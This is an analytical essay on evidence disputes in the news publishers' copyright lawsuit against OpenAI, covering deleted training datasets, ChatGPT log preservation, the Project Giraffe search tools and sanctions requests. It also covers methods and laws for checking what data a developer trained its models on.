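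Books1 and Books2 were actual training data. OpenAI used the two collections, which included books from the pirate library LibGen, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. According to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025), the company removed them from its systems in July 2022, a year before anyone sued it over training on books, and later recovered them and gave them to the authors suing it. The main issue is therefore whether OpenAI already had a duty to preserve the collections in 2022. It argues that the duty begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and that legal uncertainty about training is not enough. The authors also want to know why OpenAI removed the collections. In two letters from 2024, OpenAI said that this was "due to" their no longer being in use, but in June 2025 it took that phrase out of the letters, and it says that the real reasons are confidential legal advice. Bloomberg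 Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Judge Stein thought the lawyers' messages might be protected, but said of the company's changing position that "it's not a good look". In July 2026 the authors were planning a spoliation motion of their own.

The output logs are users' stored conversations with ChatGPT, and they record what the models produced, not what OpenAI trained them on. The plaintiffs say they first learned on 15 November 2024, the day after the erasure, how OpenAI kept and deleted these logs, so the erasure and the log deletions are easy to confuse. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, calling it "unequivocally false" that it had targeted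 user data for deletion in response to the lawsuit. Its duty to keep new logs indefinitely ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Unlike a search of the training data, a deleted conversation can't be run again, so it is much harder for OpenAI to replace. The 2026 sanctions motion centres on these logs.

The Times has also lost records. MLex's *OpenAI accuses New York Times of destroying employee questions to AI tools* reports the allegation that the newspaper destroyed evidence of its staff using AI at work. OpenAI wanted the logs of this use because they might support its argument that its products are transformative, or put the copied material to a new purpose. According to MLex's *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025), the Times replied that it had kept the "vast majority"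 of the relevant logs and described the loss of the rest as an "inadvertent deletion of a limited set".

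## Whether OpenAI could search the data itself, and how outsiders can check its answers

Two weeks before the erasure, the two sides were arguing over who should search the training data. In the joint letter of 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News asked Judge Wang to order OpenAI to identify and admit which of their works it had used to train each of eight families of models. They argued that OpenAI should have to identify the works because it had chosen to copy them. OpenAI replied that this would require it to answer almost 500 million separate requests.

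### Almost 500 million requests

The number came from two sets of requests for admission that the plaintiffs served in late October. They asked for separate answers about every work in the lawsuit, nearly 20 million at the time, or about 25 requests per work. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party normally has 30 days to answer. Whatever it admits is settled for the rest of the case unless the judge lets it withdraw the admission, and a request it ignores counts as admitted. It can answer that it doesn't know only if it has made a reasonable inquiry and the information it can "readily obtain" is not enough to admit or deny the request.

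OpenAI had a good procedural objection. Its answers were not due for another three weeks, and a party can't ask a judge to compel better answers before it has received any. The plaintiffs replied that they had been asking for the same information in other ways since February.

The 500 million figure is much less convincing as a measure of work, because a program can check every article in a single scan and write the results into a table with a row for each article and a column for each model. Deciding what to admit would be harder, since OpenAI would need a rule for how much of an article has to match. For a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl data, the company would also need records of which documents the training run used.

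OpenAI wrote that it could not "easily identify the specific content" the plaintiffs wanted, so it had let them inspect the data under Rule 34. Rule 33(d) applies the same reasoning to written questions, letting a party point to its records instead of answering if finding the answer would be about equally hard for both sides. OpenAI's lawyer had told Judge Wang in September 2024 that the company had no efficient search tools and would need as long as the plaintiffs. If OpenAI could in fact find the content more easily, there was less reason to make the plaintiffs search for it.

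### Project Giraffe and the results of June 2025

After the erasure, the parties spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In June 2025 OpenAI gave the plaintiffs some results from searching the training data for their content. News Plaintiffs trace these results to Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project on models that reproduce their training text. They report no results from the searches negotiated over the winter.

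The plaintiffs learned about Giraffe gradually. The word first appeared in June 2024, in a list of search terms OpenAI had used to look for relevant documents. By 12 February 2025 the plaintiffs had found the names of Giraffe datasets in an OpenAI document and a source code directory, and they asked about them. That June, OpenAI handed over some of these datasets but not others.

In January 2026 the plaintiffs questioned Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. A witness in this role must prepare by learning what the company knows. Judge Wang found that Monaco had not prepared adequately and ordered him to testify for another three and a half hours, according to a news report reposted by Currier. She put off a decision on sanctions until after that session, having already put one off in March, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's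 Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

Monaco testified again on 8 April. On 9 July, seventeen news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

### What the plaintiffs allege about the search tools

The News Plaintiffs allege that when they sued, OpenAI already had tools that could identify their works in its training data. They say the Giraffe staff searched training datasets for the plaintiffs' content and then "pruned" the results, keeping Times text that a model was likely to reproduce and removing the rest. They also allege that Monaco and at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew that what OpenAI had told the court was wrong.

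The public version of the motion includes the plaintiffs' description of the search tool but redacts the testimony cited to support it. Readers can't tell which datasets OpenAI searched, how thoroughly it searched them or when it first did so. The date matters because the plaintiffs say some of the Giraffe work took place after the lawsuit began. They also cite an entry in OpenAI's list of privileged documents that describes one item as "prepared at the direction of" its outside lawyers. OpenAI might be entitled to withhold an analysis its lawyers commissioned for the defence, but that would not entitle a lawyer to mislead the judge about whether the tools existed.

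Four of the five sanctions the plaintiffs request concern the output logs. For example, they want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. The allegation about the training data mainly supports the fifth, a request for costs. That request covers the time spent in the sandbox between the September 2024 hearing and the delivery of the results in June 2025. A judge who finds a violation of the discovery rules must generally award the expenses it caused, unless the conduct was "substantially justified".

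### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its opposition to the news outlets' sanctions motion in mid-August. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

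OpenAI had given a more specific answer in February 2025. In a passage the News Plaintiffs quote, it said the Giraffe search tool they had identified "did not function in a way that aligned with the request". A year later, its lawyer told the court that a Giraffe analysis was "trying to answer a different question", though a closely related one.

The "end run" argument has some force against the sanctions on the output logs, because they would relieve the plaintiffs of having to prove how often ChatGPT copied their articles. It has little force against the request for costs, which would not change what the plaintiffs have to prove.

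The motion was still pending in September, when the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment. PPC Land reports that they left out their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs because they considered those claims premature until the court ruled on sanctions. There was no public sign of a ruling by the start of December 2026.

### Whether the tool contradicts what OpenAI told the court

Even if the Giraffe tool exists as the plaintiffs describe it, it might not be able to answer their question. To stop ChatGPT from reciting news articles, OpenAI's engineers could take one dataset, pull out every page with a Times web address and keep the passages that a model was likely to repeat. They would not need articles that the model never recites, or every copy of an article on other websites. The plaintiffs wanted to know about nearly 20 million works from nine newspapers, in all the data behind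 eight families of models, so a quick search of one dataset might cover only a small part of what they wanted.

But OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that the company had no efficient tools and no advantage over the plaintiffs, which is a stronger claim than that it couldn't answer the whole question. If OpenAI had already extracted Times articles from even one dataset, it had a partial answer to the Times's February 2024 request about how much of its content was in the data. A party can't withhold a partial answer just because the full one would be hard to get. If Judge Wang had known about the tool, she might have told OpenAI to extend it.

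Two other facts give reason to doubt that OpenAI was starting from nothing. The project's name, "Giraffe", was in the list of search terms three months before the hearing, so OpenAI's lawyers had at least had the chance to see it. OpenAI had also published a ranking of the websites in WebText, so it had once been able to count that dataset's pages by publisher.

If the plaintiffs have described the tool correctly, OpenAI's statement was seriously incomplete, though not necessarily false. The missing testimony could change this assessment. The statement would be very hard to defend if the testimony described a search of every dataset, but the omission would matter much less if it described only a small test on a few thousand pages.

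The dispute over output logs shows how much the size of a search matters. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI would need to design a custom system to search its full store of conversations for matching n-grams. That autumn, during a dispute over a sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI itself proposed n-gram matching to find the relevant ones, as it reminded the judge in a letter of 14 November (OpenAI, 2025). The full store held tens of billions of conversations, so a method that was practical for the sample could still be very expensive for the rest.

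The plaintiffs overstate their case when they say they would not have needed to spend any time or money in the sandbox if OpenAI had handed over its results at the start. By their own account, they "had no way to evaluate the datasets with confidence" after receiving them in June 2025, because OpenAI had not explained what they were. They would have had the same problem in 2024, and would probably have wanted to search at least some of the training data to check the results. An award for part of the cost would therefore be easier to justify than one for all of it.

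### Checking a developer's answers

Anyone who relies on a developer's own search faces this problem, but it is much easier to check a report that an article is in the data than a report that it is absent. If OpenAI reports that an article is at line 22,107 of a particular file, an expert can open the file and look. To confirm that an article is absent, the expert has to search all the data again.

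A cheaper method is to test the developer's search on articles that outsiders already know are or aren't in the data. Suppose the plaintiffs' experts have found 300 articles in the data themselves. They mix these into a much longer list and give it to OpenAI without identifying them. If OpenAI's search misses 1 percent of the articles that are there, the chance that it finds all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So if it finds all 300, the experts can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar articles. They can also add invented articles to see whether the search reports false matches.

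The test works only if the 300 articles are typical. If the experts found them by looking for exact copies, the test would reveal little about how well OpenAI finds articles that its software split into chunks. OpenAI also has to run the same program with the same settings on the whole list.

| Method | Can it settle whether one article is in the data? | Can it show that the data is complete? |
|---|---|---|
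| Outsiders search on the developer's machines | Yes, if they find it; if not, only for the files they can see | No, unless they also have records of what the developer used |
| The developer answers under oath | An admission settles it legally; a denial depends on the search behind it | The developer can swear to it, but outsiders need other evidence to check |
| The developer searches and outsiders verify | A match is easy to check; a test can estimate how many articles the search misses | No, because a missing dataset is missing from the test too |
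| The developer publishes a summary | Almost never | No, but it can reveal a dataset that the developer has not shown |

Unlike the other methods, a sworn answer can settle whether an article was used, because a company that admits using it can't later argue in the same case that its experts disagree about the match. But a witness can testify only to what the company has found out, and Monaco's first deposition shows how little an unprepared witness may contribute. The best arrangement for the plaintiffs would probably have been a search by OpenAI, a test with known articles and a sworn statement about which datasets the search covered.

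### Whether the data is all there

None of these searches can find an article in a dataset that OpenAI has left off the machine. OpenAI promised "a reasonable search," which could leave out datasets by mistake or on purpose.

For older models, outsiders can compare the data with published figures. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists five datasets: 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl, 19 billion of WebText2, 12 billion of Books1, 55 billion of Books2 and 3 billion of Wikipedia. If an expert counted only 300 billion tokens in the Common Crawl folder, some of the data would be missing. A matching total would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the documents were the same. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no dataset sizes, so outsiders can't check that model's data this way.

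An expert could instead use the company's internal records. A training program needs the location of its data, so its configuration files and logs should contain the datasets' names. Each name should correspond to a folder on the inspection machine. The plaintiffs learned of the Giraffe datasets in a similar way, from a document and a source code directory rather than from the data itself.

Even a dataset on the machine can go unnoticed. In 2026 the plaintiffs were demanding a Giraffe collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI told them in May that the collection had been available on the training data machine since April 2025. They suggest that OpenAI had either forgotten it was there or hidden it. In either case, outsiders need a clear description of each dataset as well as access to it. The October 2024 protocol required a README file that was supposed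 to describe the training data.

### What disclosure laws add

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks them to name large public datasets and to list the top 10 percent of website domains, by amount of content, among the pages they collected from the web themselves. Small companies can list fewer. A large newspaper could probably find its website in such a list, but not any particular article. The list also would not show which articles a developer had taken from copies on smaller websites.

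The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. All eight families in the plaintiffs' request predate the rule.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points it has and whether any of it is under copyright. OpenAI has already said that its training data included news articles, so outsiders would learn very little from a "yes" on copyright.

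These summaries are more useful for checking completeness. If a developer names a dataset in a public summary but leaves it off the inspection machine, its opponents can ask about that specific omission. This works only if the summary is complete and names datasets individually. A phrase such as "publicly available internet data" is too vague for outsiders to compare with the datasets provided.

### Proving what a model was trained on

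Researchers who study AI audits have long argued that auditors need access to more than a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between auditors who can only send prompts to a model, those who can examine its internal workings, and those who can also see information such as its training data and documentation. To protect trade secrets, it suggests having auditors work under supervision at secure sites. The locked room in San Francisco was such a site, though the people in it were adversaries in a lawsuit rather than independent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest is designed to hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors.

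Access to a dataset still doesn't prove that a company trained a particular model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check this, in which the developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier can rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check that the result is close to the next one. A model also tends to predict text unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can test whether each saved copy does so for the data the developer says it was just trained on.

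These checks could expose a developer that had left out a large dataset, but they would be much less likely to detect the omission of a single newspaper article. Two runs of the same training program can produce slightly different models because of small variations in how the hardware does the arithmetic. The verifier therefore has to allow for small differences, and one article among billions of documents may change the model by less than the amount allowed. The verifier also needs access to the model and its data, which developers are reluctant to give.

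A newer approach uses processors that can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of what it did. In *Laminator* (2025), Duddu and colleagues use such hardware to produce signed statements about a model, including which dataset it was trained on. The record identifies the dataset by a hash, which would change if anyone altered the data. A search program could run in the same way and produce a signed statement that it had looked for an article in the dataset with that hash and found no match. An outsider could then trust a negative answer without seeing the data, provided that the hardware was secure and the program could reliably find matches.

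A developer has to set up this kind of record before it trains the model. Signing a dataset today would prove that nobody changed it afterward, but not that OpenAI used it to train GPT-4 several years earlier.
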